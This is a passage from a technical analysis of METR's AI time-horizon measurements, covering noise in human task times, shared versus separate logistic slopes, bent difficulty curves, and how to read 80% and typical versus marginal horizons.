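A systematic error in the times harms a comparison less. METR thinks its human times are probably too long for experts who already know the project. If all the times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons grow by that factor and the slopes don't change. If the error instead grows with task length, so that the recorded time is proportional to the true time raised to some power a, then every β is divided by a, and both ln(h_A/h_B) and the difference in 1/β are multiplied by a. Their ratio, which gives the log-odds at the crossing point, stays the same, so the curves cross at a different recorded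 task length but at the same success rate.

Even if task times were measured perfectly, the success curve would still be somewhat flattened, because tasks of equal length differ in how hard they are for models. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separated the curve for a typical task from the average over all tasks, which changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

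### Estimating what the noise does

SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation, is a statistical method from the 1990s for data whose noise can't be removed. It uses the fact that adding more noise is easy, and refits to see what changes. Barry applied it as follows.

1. Barry took the estimated noise as the starting level. On the scale of natural logs, its standard deviation is 1.05 for a length that researchers estimated and 0.78/√n for a task with n successful timings. The very short single-step tasks counted as noise-free.
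2. Barry then added random noise with λ times the variance already present. For each value of λ, this produced 200 altered copies of the data.
3. METR's usual fit gave a horizon for every copy.
4. An exponential curve, exp(cλ), described how the ratio of the new horizon to the original one grew with λ.
5. Finally, Barry read the curve at λ = −1, the point at which the original noise would be gone. This multiplies the original horizon by exp(−c).

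The adjustment lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This means c ≈ 0.45, so doubling the noise variance lengthened the horizon by about 57% on average. The 80% horizon rose slightly, from 70 minutes to 76. The two adjusted horizons give a slope of 0.77, up from 0.60. Among models older than Opus 4.5, the adjustment barely changed 50% horizons but consistently raised 80% horizons.

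Those are point estimates from an extrapolation, and the simulations behind them varied a lot. With added noise about as large as the noise already present, the 95% range for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from no change to an increase of 150%. Barry's best guess is that correcting for noise would cut leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible, and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, with a range of 0% to 50%. As a cruder check, Barry capped every task's length at eight hours. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't account for the long horizons.

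The direction of the adjustment also depends on the kind of error. SIMEX assumes that people's times scatter around the true length. With Berkson error, the true lengths scatter around the recorded one, as when researchers put a group of tasks down as "four hours" and the true lengths vary around four hours. This kind of error does not flatten the slope in a straight-line regression. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that adding noise moves the estimates in the same direction in both cases, so we can't tell from the simulations which one applies. If the error is Berkson error, SIMEX corrects for a distortion that isn't there. In Zhao's worked example, with noise of the size Barry estimated, the over-correction was 5.5% to 9.9%, though this was for the horizontal gap between the curve for passing a task once and the curve for passing it twice, not for the horizon itself.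 Researchers' estimates plausibly contain both kinds of error, so 0.77 is better read as a sign that the true slope could be well above 0.60 than as a measurement of it.

### Separate slopes or one shared slope

These disturbances make a fitted slope less trustworthy, but the models' slopes may still really differ. One way to check is to compare how well a shared slope and separate slopes predict results left out of the fit. For each model and each family of related tasks, Barry set aside that model's runs on the family, fitted the curve to the remaining data, and predicted the success rates on the missing tasks. Leaving out single tasks would have made the test too easy, because closely related tasks would have stayed in the data.

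Barry scored the predictions by squared error and by log-likelihood, which gives more weight to confident mistakes. The shared-slope fit beat the alternatives on both measures, and Nguyen and Fithian later got the same result. Most of the other logistic fits and two non-logistic curves performed about equally well. Barry had first tried a milder approach, a penalty that pulls each model's slope towards the average slope instead of towards zero. Predictions kept improving as the penalty grew stronger, and in the limit this penalty gives every model the same slope.

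A shared slope can predict better than separate slopes even if it is wrong for every model. Separate estimates are right on average but have a lot of random error (variance). Using one slope for all the models removes most of that variance but adds bias, which is the distance between the shared slope and each model's true slope. The shared slope predicts better whenever the bias is smaller than the random error it removes.

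For example, suppose the models' true slopes average 0.87 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and we can estimate each one with a standard error of 0.2. Separate estimates are typically off by 0.2, and the shared value by only 0.1. The best compromise between the two has a typical error of 0.089, which is so close to the shared value's error that the difference would be hard to detect in a held-out test. Yet most true slopes lie between 0.67 and 1.07, so models with the same 50% horizon could have 80% horizons that differ by up to a factor of about two. A shared slope would therefore predict better than separate estimates, even though it would rule out some real crossings.

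The test is also weak because changing the slope barely changes most predictions. The shared-slope fit puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 8.4 hours and its 80% horizon at about 1.6 hours. (Barry's noise-adjusted results imply these figures, along with a shared slope of about 0.84.) The two fits then predict the following success rates:

| Human time | Separate slope | Shared slope |
|---|---|---|
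| 15 minutes | 91% | 95% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 77% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 51% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |

For tasks of up to eight hours, the predictions never differ by much more than five percentage points, although the 50% horizons differ by 3.6 hours. The gap between the predictions becomes large only for longer tasks, and there are few of those to test it on.

The shared-slope fit is also much less sensitive to noise in the human times. SIMEX lowers its 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, close to the 7 hours 38 minutes from the separate-slope fit. When Barry also left out the public tasks, the adjusted figures gave a slope of 0.84 with the separate-slope fit and 0.83 with the shared-slope fit. So noise and a few public tasks could entirely explain why Opus 4.6's curve is unusually flat, although SIMEX is too uncertain to prove it.

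With a shared slope, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 rises from 70 minutes to about 96, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90. Gemini's horizon would probably fall, because its curve is steeper than average. The choice of fit alone can therefore remove the reversal, which weakens the case for preferring Gemini on short tasks.

### Fitted slopes across models and suites

Zhao fitted separate slopes, without METR's old penalty, to the public results from METR's first two suites. The table lists the slopes for models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, converted from the 1/β values in Zhao's appendix.

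| Model | β on TH1.0 | β on TH1.1 | 50% horizon on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.92 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 0.87 | 100 min |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 0.95 | 100 min |
| o3 | 1.07 | 0.90 | 188 min |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 1.01 | 218 min |
| GPT-5 | 1.11 | 0.79 | 241 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 294 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.88 | 0.87 | 336 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.69 | 465 min |
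| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.61 | 664 min |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 0.67 | 1,029 min |

Zhao reports no intervals for these slopes, but comparing the two suites gives some idea of how stable they are. GPT-5's slope fell by 0.32 between the suites, a change 80% as large as the 0.40 gap between the steepest and flattest models on TH1.1. The model was the same both times, but METR had changed the tasks and, as it explained when it released TH1.1, the software for running them.

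The choice of analysis can matter as much as the choice of tasks. In METR's published TH1.0 figures, Opus 4.5 has a flatter curve than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a slope of 0.58 against 0.82. In Zhao's fit to the same release, Opus 4.5 has the steeper curve, with a slope of 1.00 against 0.88. In that fit, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also has the longer time horizon at both thresholds, with 195 minutes against 132 at 50% and about 41 against 33 at 80%. Zhao dropped runs with fatal errors and tasks with only one run, and weighted the rest a little differently from METR. Both choices are defensible, so the public data don't settle which of these two models has the flatter curve.

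### Whether newer models have flatter curves

The three models with the longest horizons in the table also have the three lowest slopes. If curves really flatten as models improve, a 50% horizon overstates progress at higher success rates. An exchange on LessWrong raised this possibility before METR corrected its fit. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* regressed METR's slope coefficients on release dates and found them rising over time. The post's coefficients are negative, so a rise towards zero means a flatter curve. The trend had a p-value of about 0.04 for OpenAI's chat models. Across all companies, it became statistically significant only when Opus 4.5 was added.

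A commenter posted the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon for twelve OpenAI models and saw no consistent trend. A higher ratio means a flatter curve. The oldest model, a version of GPT-3.5, has a ratio of 3.5. The others range from 4.3 to 6.8 in no clear order, with GPT-4 at 5.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 5.4. Converting the ratios to slopes and leaving out GPT-3.5 gives a practically flat trend line. The post's author objected that the commenter's values were imprecise and the list of models was different, but also called the slope trend "quite noisy" and advised against extrapolating it on its own.

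The wider trend depends on Opus 4.5, whose slope on that suite is 0.58 or 1.00 depending on the analysis. The later TH1.1 results look like better evidence, since three strong models from two companies all have flat curves. But these models are also the closest to the end of the suite, where missing long tasks and noisy human times flatten a curve most. Testing the same models on a suite with many more tasks beyond 16 hours would help show whether the flatness comes from the models or from these limits of the suite.

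### A procedure for two models

Readers can sometimes tell from published horizons which kind of fit produced them. With a shared slope, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is the same for every model, apart from rounding, so if the ratios differ by more than that, the models have separate slopes. This check is worth making before comparing figures across METR's releases, including the November 2026 update, where Kinniment and colleagues put the time-horizon diagnostics in an appendix.

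METR's published error bars aren't enough to test a difference in slope. METR resamples the tasks independently for each model, but the two models attempted mostly the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. For example, a sample with many deceptively hard short tasks flattens both curves. Suppose each model's 1/β has a standard error of 0.15 and the errors have a correlation of 0.6. The difference then has a standard error of 0.13, whereas treating the errors as independent would give 0.21. Someone with the run-level data can account for this correlation.

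1. Keep only the tasks that both models attempted, from the same suite, with the same weights and the same rules for excluding runs.
2. Draw task families at random with repeats allowed, and use the same draw for both models. Do the same with the tasks inside each family. Then resample each model's own runs.
3. Fit a separate slope for each model and record the difference in 1/β. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If it includes zero, the data are consistent with parallel curves.
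4. In each repetition, also record the crossing point and which model leads at every success rate that matters to the decision. The crossing point needs care because its formula divides by the difference in 1/β. For a model with a 67% longer 50% horizon than its rival, a difference of 0.1 puts the crossing at 99.4% success, and a difference of −0.1 puts it at 0.6%. An average of such values means nothing. The share of repetitions in which the leader at 50% trails at 80% is easier to interpret.
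5. Leave out one task family at a time and compare the held-out errors of the separate-slope and shared-slope fits. It's best to estimate the shared slope from all the available models, since two are too few to give a stable average.
6. Repeat the analysis without the public tasks, with lengths capped at eight hours, and with failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes. The last of these is a test of sensitivity and not a correction, because those failures really happened.

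If the shared slope predicts at least as well and the interval for the difference in 1/β includes zero, the shared-slope horizons are the better basis for ranking the two models. If the interval excludes zero and the reversal still appears after the changes in step 6, the user should choose between the models at the task length or success rate the work requires.

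## Checking whether success falls evenly with log task length

In METR's formula, a model's log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time human time doubles. If the log-odds instead fall steeply over some task lengths and hardly at all over others, no single β describes the curve, and the fitted slope depends partly on where the model's results lie.

Kwa, writing for METR, preferred a more flexible curve in principle but said there were too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. In the research note for METR (2026), Barry fitted several flexible curves to each model separately. One, a local regression, predicted new tasks about as well as METR's own fit, but none did better than straight lines with a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian dealt with the shortage of tasks by fitting one flexible curve to all the models at once.

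### One bent curve for all the models

Their October 2026 paper covers 26 models and 228 tasks, and compares four fits. Two of them are the straight-line fits already described, with separate slopes and with a shared slope. The shared-slope fit is their baseline. A third, the spline fit, keeps the shared slope but lets the line bend:

log-odds of success for model j on a task of length t = α_j − β · f(log₂ t)

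Here α_j is the model's ability, and f is a function that converts human time into difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian make f a monotone spline. A spline is a smooth curve built from short polynomial pieces, so it can be steep in one place and flat in another. "Monotone" means that it never goes down, so a longer task can't count as easier. If f is a straight line, the spline fit matches the baseline. Difficulty has no natural unit, because doubling every difficulty and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged.

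The fourth is an item-response fit, which also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. A task's difficulty is f(log₂ t) plus one deviation for its family and another for the task itself. The family deviation serves the same purpose as METR's square-root weighting, since it accounts for related tasks being hard or easy together. To get a success curve, Nguyen and Fithian average over the difficulties that a new task from a new family might have at each length.

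This fit also gives less weight to repeated runs. If a model's runs on the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures, given the baseline's success rates. The actual share is 83%, so eight runs on one task contain much less information than single runs on eight tasks.

The fitted f is close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so longer tasks in that range are barely more difficult for AI. A straight line can't match this flat stretch, and it fits worst for models whose success rates are near 50% there. For six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new fits changed the 50% horizon substantially, in some cases moving it outside METR's 95% interval.

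The baseline and the two new fits give nearly the same curves for the strongest models. The flat stretch therefore probably explains little of the difference in slope between models like Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose success rates drop mostly on longer tasks.

### Scoring a horizon directly

A fit can predict success well at most task lengths and still cross 80% at the wrong task length. Nguyen and Fithian use elementary scores to judge the horizons themselves. For a chosen success rate q, a failed run on a task shorter than the fit's q-horizon adds q to the score, a successful run on a longer task adds 1 − q, and all other runs add nothing. The fit with the lowest total is best.

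Suppose the true success rate at some task length is p. Under these penalties, each run at that length adds q(1−p) on average if the horizon is longer than the task, and (1−q)p if it is shorter. The longer horizon has the lower expected penalty exactly when p is greater than q, so the expected penalty is lowest when the horizon is where the true curve crosses q.

Suppose a model passes seven of ten runs on one-hour tasks. At q = 80%, the penalty is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 for a horizon of more than an hour and 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 for a shorter one, so the 80% horizon should be under an hour. At q = 50%, the penalties are 1.5 and 3.5, so the 50% horizon should be over an hour.

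*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) also gives the score an economic meaning for forecasts in general. For delegating work, q = 80% suits someone for whom a failed task is four times as bad as holding back a task the model would have completed.

A Murphy diagram plots the average elementary score of each fit against q, from 0 to 1. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues named it in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) after Murphy, who had drawn similar diagrams of economic decisions in the 1970s. If one fit's curve is lower than another's at every q, that fit also scores better under every proper scoring rule, because every such rule is a weighted mixture of elementary scores. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving honest probabilities. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability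 and the outcome (1 or 0), weights all values of q equally, while the log score puts much more weight on values near 0 and 1.

If two Murphy curves cross, which forecast is better depends on the scoring rule. In a solar-flare example from Dimitriadis and colleagues, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a slightly better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinitely bad log score, because at least once it had been completely certain and wrong. In the time-horizon work, each Murphy curve describes a fit, so a crossing means that different fits are better at different success rates, not that two AI models swap ranks.

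### How strong the evidence for the bend is

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from fits to the other four. They scored the predictions with the log score, the Brier score, and elementary scores at 50% and 80%. Because an elementary score at a single percentage is noisy, they averaged each one over five percentage points on either side. They calculated all four scores with three weightings, which gave 12 metrics. The weightings count tasks equally, count families equally, or use METR's compromise between the two.

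The shared-slope baseline beat separate slopes on 11 of the 12 metrics, in line with Barry's result. Separate slopes did better only on the elementary score around 50% with tasks weighted equally, which directly tests the 50% horizon. The spline fit and the item-response fit both had better point estimates than the baseline on all 12 metrics.

The uncertainty is considerable. Nguyen and Fithian treat the task family as the unit when they calculate intervals, so the whole dataset amounts to 79 observations. Most of the intervals for individual models include zero, and the evidence for the new fits comes from pooling all 26 models. Winning on all 12 metrics is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the metrics tend to agree. They all use the same runs, and the Brier and log scores are mixtures of elementary scores.

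Much of the improvement comes from the models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, as we'd expect if the flat stretch is real. In the Murphy diagram, the baseline is worse at nearly every success rate above 40%, so we have more reason to prefer the new fits for estimating 50% and 80% horizons than for estimating a 20% horizon.

### The same ranking, but unequal steps

Suppose that f and β really are the same for all models. In the spline fit, the log-odds of models A and B then differ by α_A − α_B on every task, whatever its length. Their curves never cross, and every threshold ranks them the same way. (The item-response fit averages over easier and harder tasks, which changes the size of the gap at different lengths but not which model is ahead.)

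The ratio of their horizons is another matter. In the spline fit, the two q-horizons satisfy

f(log₂ t_q,A) − f(log₂ t_q,B) = (α_A − α_B)/β

The right-hand side doesn't depend on q, so the horizons are the same distance apart in difficulty at every q, but this holds in log time only if f is linear.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Let β = 1, and let difficulty rise by 0.6 with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.1. Models X, Y and Z have 50% horizons of 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours.

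| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Slope implied by the two horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 min | 26 sec | 28% | 0.71 |
| Y | 30 min | 38 sec | 35% | 0.36 |
| Z | 5 h | 60 min | 80% | 0.87 |

Y's horizon is ten times X's, and Z's is ten times Y's. But ability rises by 0.33 from X to Y and by 1.99, six times as much, from Y to Z. Someone with one-hour tasks would hardly notice the difference between X and Y but would benefit greatly from Z. Nguyen and Fithian found similar unevenness in METR's data. The ratios also change with the threshold. At 80% success, Y's horizon is only 1.5 times X's, and Z's is about 95 times Y's.

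Horizons in the flat stretch are also sensitive to small changes in ability. An increase of 0.1 in ability doubles a five-minute horizon but lengthens a two-hour horizon by only 12%. An error of the same size in measuring ability shifts the horizon just as much, so horizons in this range are hard to estimate as well as to interpret.

The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for getting a slope from two published horizons. That formula assumes a straight line, so it gives three different slopes for models that share one β. With those slopes, the crossing formula would predict that X overtakes Y at success rates above 84%, although Y is better on every task. So before attributing a reversal to unequal slopes, it is worth checking whether either model's 50% or 80% horizon lies where f bends.

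Unequal slopes and a bent f need different corrections. When slopes differ, the ranking can depend on the threshold even if difficulty rises evenly with log time. Forcing all the models to share a slope stops their curves from crossing but leaves the bend in f. When f bends, the ranking can be right at every threshold while the ratios between models' task lengths mislead about how much better one model is. Straightening the scale with f makes equal steps comparable, though the models' slopes may still differ on the new scale.

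### Checking predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian ask two questions about any benchmark that expresses ability in human time. Predictiveness is whether human time predicts how hard tasks are for AI. Comparability is whether the relationship between time and difficulty is the same across the scale, so that equal ratios of horizon mean equal gains. They assume that the tasks represent real work, that one ability and one difficulty are enough to describe success, and that human time has a consistent meaning and is measured well.

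A reader can check predictiveness for two models by comparing their success rates at each model's 50% horizon. In the invented example, X succeeds on 50% of three-minute tasks and Y on 58%. On half-hour tasks, X succeeds on 42% and Y on 50%. Y's horizon is ten times X's, but its success rate is only eight percentage points higher at either length, so calling the difference a large gain would be misleading. Z succeeds on 88% of half-hour tasks, compared with Y's 50%, and on 50% of five-hour tasks, compared with Y's 12%. The ratio of horizons is the same for both pairs, but the gap in success between Y and Z is 38 points, so comparability fails.

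One diagnostic plot shows f itself, with human time on a log scale on the horizontal axis and difficulty for AI on the vertical axis. Each task is a point, with its difficulty estimated from the models' results, and f runs through the points with a band showing how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian add a straight reference line that rises 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log time. A straight relationship this steep would explain about half the variance in difficulty, because 0.71² is about 0.5. Time predicts difficulty reasonably well where f is at least as steep as this line, but not where f is much flatter. A change in steepness along the scale is a warning that results may not be comparable.

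The points in their version of the plot lie somewhat closer to f than the raw results would, because each task's estimated difficulty combines the models' passes and failures with the difficulty the fit predicts for a task of that length. Estimating the difficulties without using human time would give a stricter check.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, made a similar comparison and found a roughly straight line. They estimated task difficulties from models' results on several benchmarks, then plotted them against log human time for METR's original 170 tasks. The line explained 81% of the variance. This is compatible with the flat stretch, which covers fewer than four of the nearly 17 doublings between the shortest task (one second) and the longest (30 hours). A straight line can fit well overall and still be wrong there. The two groups also used different versions of the task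 suite.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. If ability rises steadily over time, and METR's horizons grow exponentially, then ability must be proportional to the log of the horizon. But METR calculated those horizons by assuming a straight line, so the argument is partly circular and is weaker evidence than the regression.

In the other diagnostic plot, Nguyen and Fithian draw a line for each of seven task lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours, with each length about four times the one before. Each line shows the models' predicted success rates, in log-odds, against release date. Wide gaps between the lines mean that human time is a good predictor, and gaps of unequal width mean that equal ratios of time aren't equal steps in difficulty. In their data, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes are close together.

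This plot is useful only if the fit allows f to curve. A straight-line fit with a shared slope makes the gaps equal regardless of the data. For example, with a slope of 0.87, the lines for task lengths a factor of four apart are always 1.2 apart in log-odds.

Readers with run-level data can do a rough version of this check without fitting a spline. They can sort the tasks into bins that each span a factor of four in human time, calculate one model's success rate in each bin, and convert the rates to log-odds. If difficulty rises evenly, the log-odds should fall by similar amounts from bin to bin. Each bin needs a fair number of tasks from different families, and the check works best for models that neither pass nor fail almost everything. Repeating it for several models helps distinguish a bend in f from a weakness particular to one model.

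Both plots depend on the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons allowing for uncertainty in those times, which widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If every time were wrong by the same factor, f would shift sideways and keep its shape, but an error that varies with task length would bend it. Such an error would arise if more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and f would look too steep there.

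The shape of f is also specific to the tasks used to estimate it. Nguyen and Fithian warn that f could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, and that checks based on a straight-line fit wouldn't detect this. Six weeks later, METR released TH2, which has much longer tasks. The relationship may not be straight on TH2 even if it was on the earlier suites, so the conversion needs to be estimated again.

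### Testing for crossings after allowing for the bend

Nguyen and Fithian cannot show that models' curves don't cross, because both of their new fits impose a common slope. They compared shared and separate slopes only for straight lines, and a shared slope can predict better even when the true slopes differ. None of the four fits combines a bent f with separate slopes:

log-odds = α_j − β_j · f(log₂ t)

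With this fit, two models' curves cross where difficulty equals (α_A − α_B)/(β_A − β_B), and f converts that difficulty back into a task length. Someone with the run-level data could estimate f from all the models and use it in place of log time in each model's logistic regression. They could then repeat the paired resampling described earlier, re-estimating f in every sample because it is uncertain too. If two models' slopes differ on the log-time scale but not on this one, the apparent crossing probably came from the bend. If the slopes still differ, and the fit with separate slopes predicts held-out tasks at least as well, the case for a real crossing is stronger.

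## Reading an 80% or 99% horizon

A common response to the weaknesses of a single threshold is to publish a second. METR reports an 80% horizon beside each 50% horizon, but the two are not separate measurements of the model, because both come from the same fitted curve, which has only two parameters.

### What the second number adds

The 80% horizon is h · 4^(−1/β), where h is the model's 50% horizon and β is its slope, so a reader who has both values can calculate it without the task results. It provides information that h alone doesn't, but it is only as reliable as β.

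A model's 50% and 80% horizons determine its fitted logistic curve, so horizons at other thresholds add no information. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, for example, the curve makes the 90% horizon 13 times shorter than the 50% horizon, the 95% horizon 31 times shorter and the 99% horizon 207 times shorter. In a fit where all models share one slope, the 80% horizon also adds nothing to a comparison between models, because its ratio to the 50% horizon is the same for every model.

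People still treat the 80% horizon as separate evidence. When METR published its results for GPT-5, tdo (2025) compared them with o3's in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*. The 50% horizon had risen from 92 minutes to 137, and the 80% horizon from 20 minutes to 25. One reply called the 25-minute figure strong evidence against AI 2027, a forecast of very fast progress in which the 80% horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025.

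The 80% horizon grew more slowly because GPT-5's fitted curve was flatter, with a slope of 0.82 compared with 0.91 for o3. Zhao's fit to the same suite gave GPT-5 a slope of 1.11, slightly steeper than o3's. With that slope and METR's 50% horizon of 137 minutes, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be 39 minutes. The reply's conclusion still holds, since 39 minutes is far below four hours, but a closer comparison could easily depend on which slope is right.

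### How progress on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon

In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa warns that progress on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. In an invented example, two versions of a model attempt ten tasks at each of four lengths, and the second version does better only on the longest tasks.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute tasks passed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
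| 1-hour tasks passed | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 4-hour tasks passed | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 16-hour tasks passed | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Fitted slope β | 1.09 | 0.76 |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 120 min | 171 min |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 34 min | 27 min |

The second version did at least as well at every length, yet its 80% horizon is a fifth shorter. Its two extra successes flatten the fitted line, so the predicted success rate on 15-minute tasks falls from 91% to 86%, although both versions passed 90% of them. A straight line in log-odds through only the 15-minute and one-hour results gives an 80% horizon of about 34 minutes for both versions.

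Taking logarithms of the 80% formula shows when this happens:

ln t_80% = ln h − 1.39/β

The 80% horizon falls whenever 1.39 times the rise in 1/β exceeds the rise in ln h. In the example, these values are 0.57 and 0.35, so it falls. A new model with a longer 50% horizon but a shorter 80% horizon than its predecessor may have become worse at short tasks, or it may only have become better at long ones. Comparing the two models' success rates on short tasks shows which happened.

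METR did not design its method for the 80% horizon, which Kwa describes as "kind of an afterthought", included to check that the trend didn't depend on the choice of 50%. A more flexible curve would also take longer to fit, and METR's analysis involves about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the error bars.

### Doubling times at 50% and 80%

Suppose ln h rises by g per year across successive models, and 1/β rises by c per year. Then ln t_80% rises by g − 1.39c per year, by the formula above. The 50% and 80% horizons have the same doubling time only if 1/β has no trend over release dates (c = 0).

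Kwa and colleagues found that from 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. These doubling times imply that 1/β fell by only about 0.013 per year, compared with an average of roughly 1.15, so slopes had practically no overall trend in that period.

The matching doubling times are much weaker evidence that the 80% horizons themselves are right. If all of those horizons were ten times too long, they would still double every 204 days. Fitting every model with the same slope would make the two doubling times identical whatever the data. Errors in human times also affect horizons more than trends. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

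A change in slope is also hard to detect from doubling times. If 1/β rose by 0.1 per year, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon would double in five years, but the 80% doubling time would be 233 days instead of 207, still within METR's 95% interval for the 50% figure (166 to 240 days). From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the average doubling times were similarly close, at roughly 140 days for the 50% horizon and 155 days for the 80% horizon, even though Opus 4.6 has one of the flattest curves METR has fitted.

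METR says on its time-horizon page that it expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are so similar. This would be true if slopes stayed constant and the logistic curve held near 100% success. The matching doubling times support constant slopes for models up to early 2025, but they don't test whether the curve holds near 100%.

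### A typical task or a random one

"80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean two things, because some one-hour tasks are much harder for models than others. Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) separates them. The typical 80% horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task picked at random from all those of that length. ("Marginal" is the statistician's word for a probability averaged over something else, here the difficulty of the tasks.)

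Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1 on typical tasks. Suppose also that at every length, a third of tasks are typical, a third are as easy as typical tasks one-tenth their length, and a third are as hard as typical tasks ten times their length.

| Human time | Easy tasks | Typical tasks | Hard tasks | Random task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 91% | 50% | 9% | 50% |
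| 15 min | 98% | 80% | 29% | 69% |
| 6 min | 99% | 91% | 50% | 80% |

At one hour, the success rate is 41 points higher on easy tasks than on typical ones and 41 points lower on hard tasks, so the differences cancel out in the average. At 15 minutes, it is only 18 points higher on easy tasks, because success can't exceed 100%, but 51 points lower on hard tasks, which pulls the average below the typical rate. The typical 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes and the marginal one 6 minutes, although the two definitions give the same 50% horizon.

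Moss estimated both the typical and the marginal horizon from METR's data with a Bayesian item-response model. In this model, a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take but also varies randomly between tasks, and each task has its own slope. At 80% success, the two horizons differed by about a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21.1 minutes and the marginal one 0.8 minutes, while METR had published about 15. Moss took METR's figure to be roughly the typical horizon, argued that the marginal one matters in practice, and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

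The effect on forecasts is smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 26-fold gap is 4.7 doublings, or 20 months at Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months. Moss's exponential trend reaches an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 by the typical definition and 20 months later, in October 2030, by the marginal one.

Kwa and Barry replied in the comments that METR's curve is already closer to the marginal version. METR fits the curve to every run on every task, so its success rate for one-hour tasks reflects the easy ones as well as the hard ones. Moss conceded that it was wrong to call METR's figure typical but doubted that it was marginal either, because METR's fit never explicitly averages over task difficulties.

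Kwa and Barry are right about this. The pass rate among tasks of one length is already an average over their difficulties. In the example above, someone could count passes without knowing the tasks' difficulties and find 69% at 15 minutes and 80% at six. METR fits the logistic curve to such averages, though its shape may fit them imperfectly.

That makes the size of Moss's gap harder to explain. For the strongest model in the analysis, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa read the typical horizon as about 110 minutes and the marginal horizon as 5 minutes. METR's figure is 42 minutes. If METR's curve approximates the marginal version, its figure should be close to 5 minutes. Kwa would also expect it to be lower than the marginal horizon, since noise in the human times flattens the curve.

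Barry suspected that tasks whose lengths researchers had only estimated were affecting Moss's result. Moss's fit uses a single parameter for how far difficulty differs from what human time would predict, so it treats errors in those estimates as variation in difficulty. Barry's separate Bayesian fit calculates horizons only for tasks with measured times. On TH1.0, its marginal 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's, rather than a tenth of them. Barry thought the selection of tasks accounted for some of the increase, and most of the differences were within the margins of error.

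Errors in the estimated times are probably only part of the explanation, because a tenfold gap requires such a large spread in difficulty. If every task had a slope of 1, difficulty would need a standard deviation of about 4 in natural log units. About a third of tasks would then be more than 50 times harder or easier than expected from their length. Barry's research note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), gives a standard deviation of only 1.05 for the errors in estimated lengths. Because variances add, these errors would account for about 7% of the total variance. Variation in the tasks' slopes could also contribute. So could the very short tasks, since Moss found that their lengths contain almost no information about difficulty.

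Other analyses also suggest a much longer marginal horizon than Moss's. In Gulyas's isotonic fit, which follows average success rates directly, Opus 4.5's success rate doesn't fall to 80% until tasks reach 1.5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian's item-response fit also gives marginal horizons, and it nearly matches the shared-slope logistic fit for the strongest models. If Opus 4.5's marginal 80% horizon were five minutes, it would fail one in five tasks of that length, but METR's published horizons imply that it fails about one in 18. Moss's distinction is important, but the evidence doesn't support dividing METR's 80% horizons by ten.

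### What a 99% horizon would require

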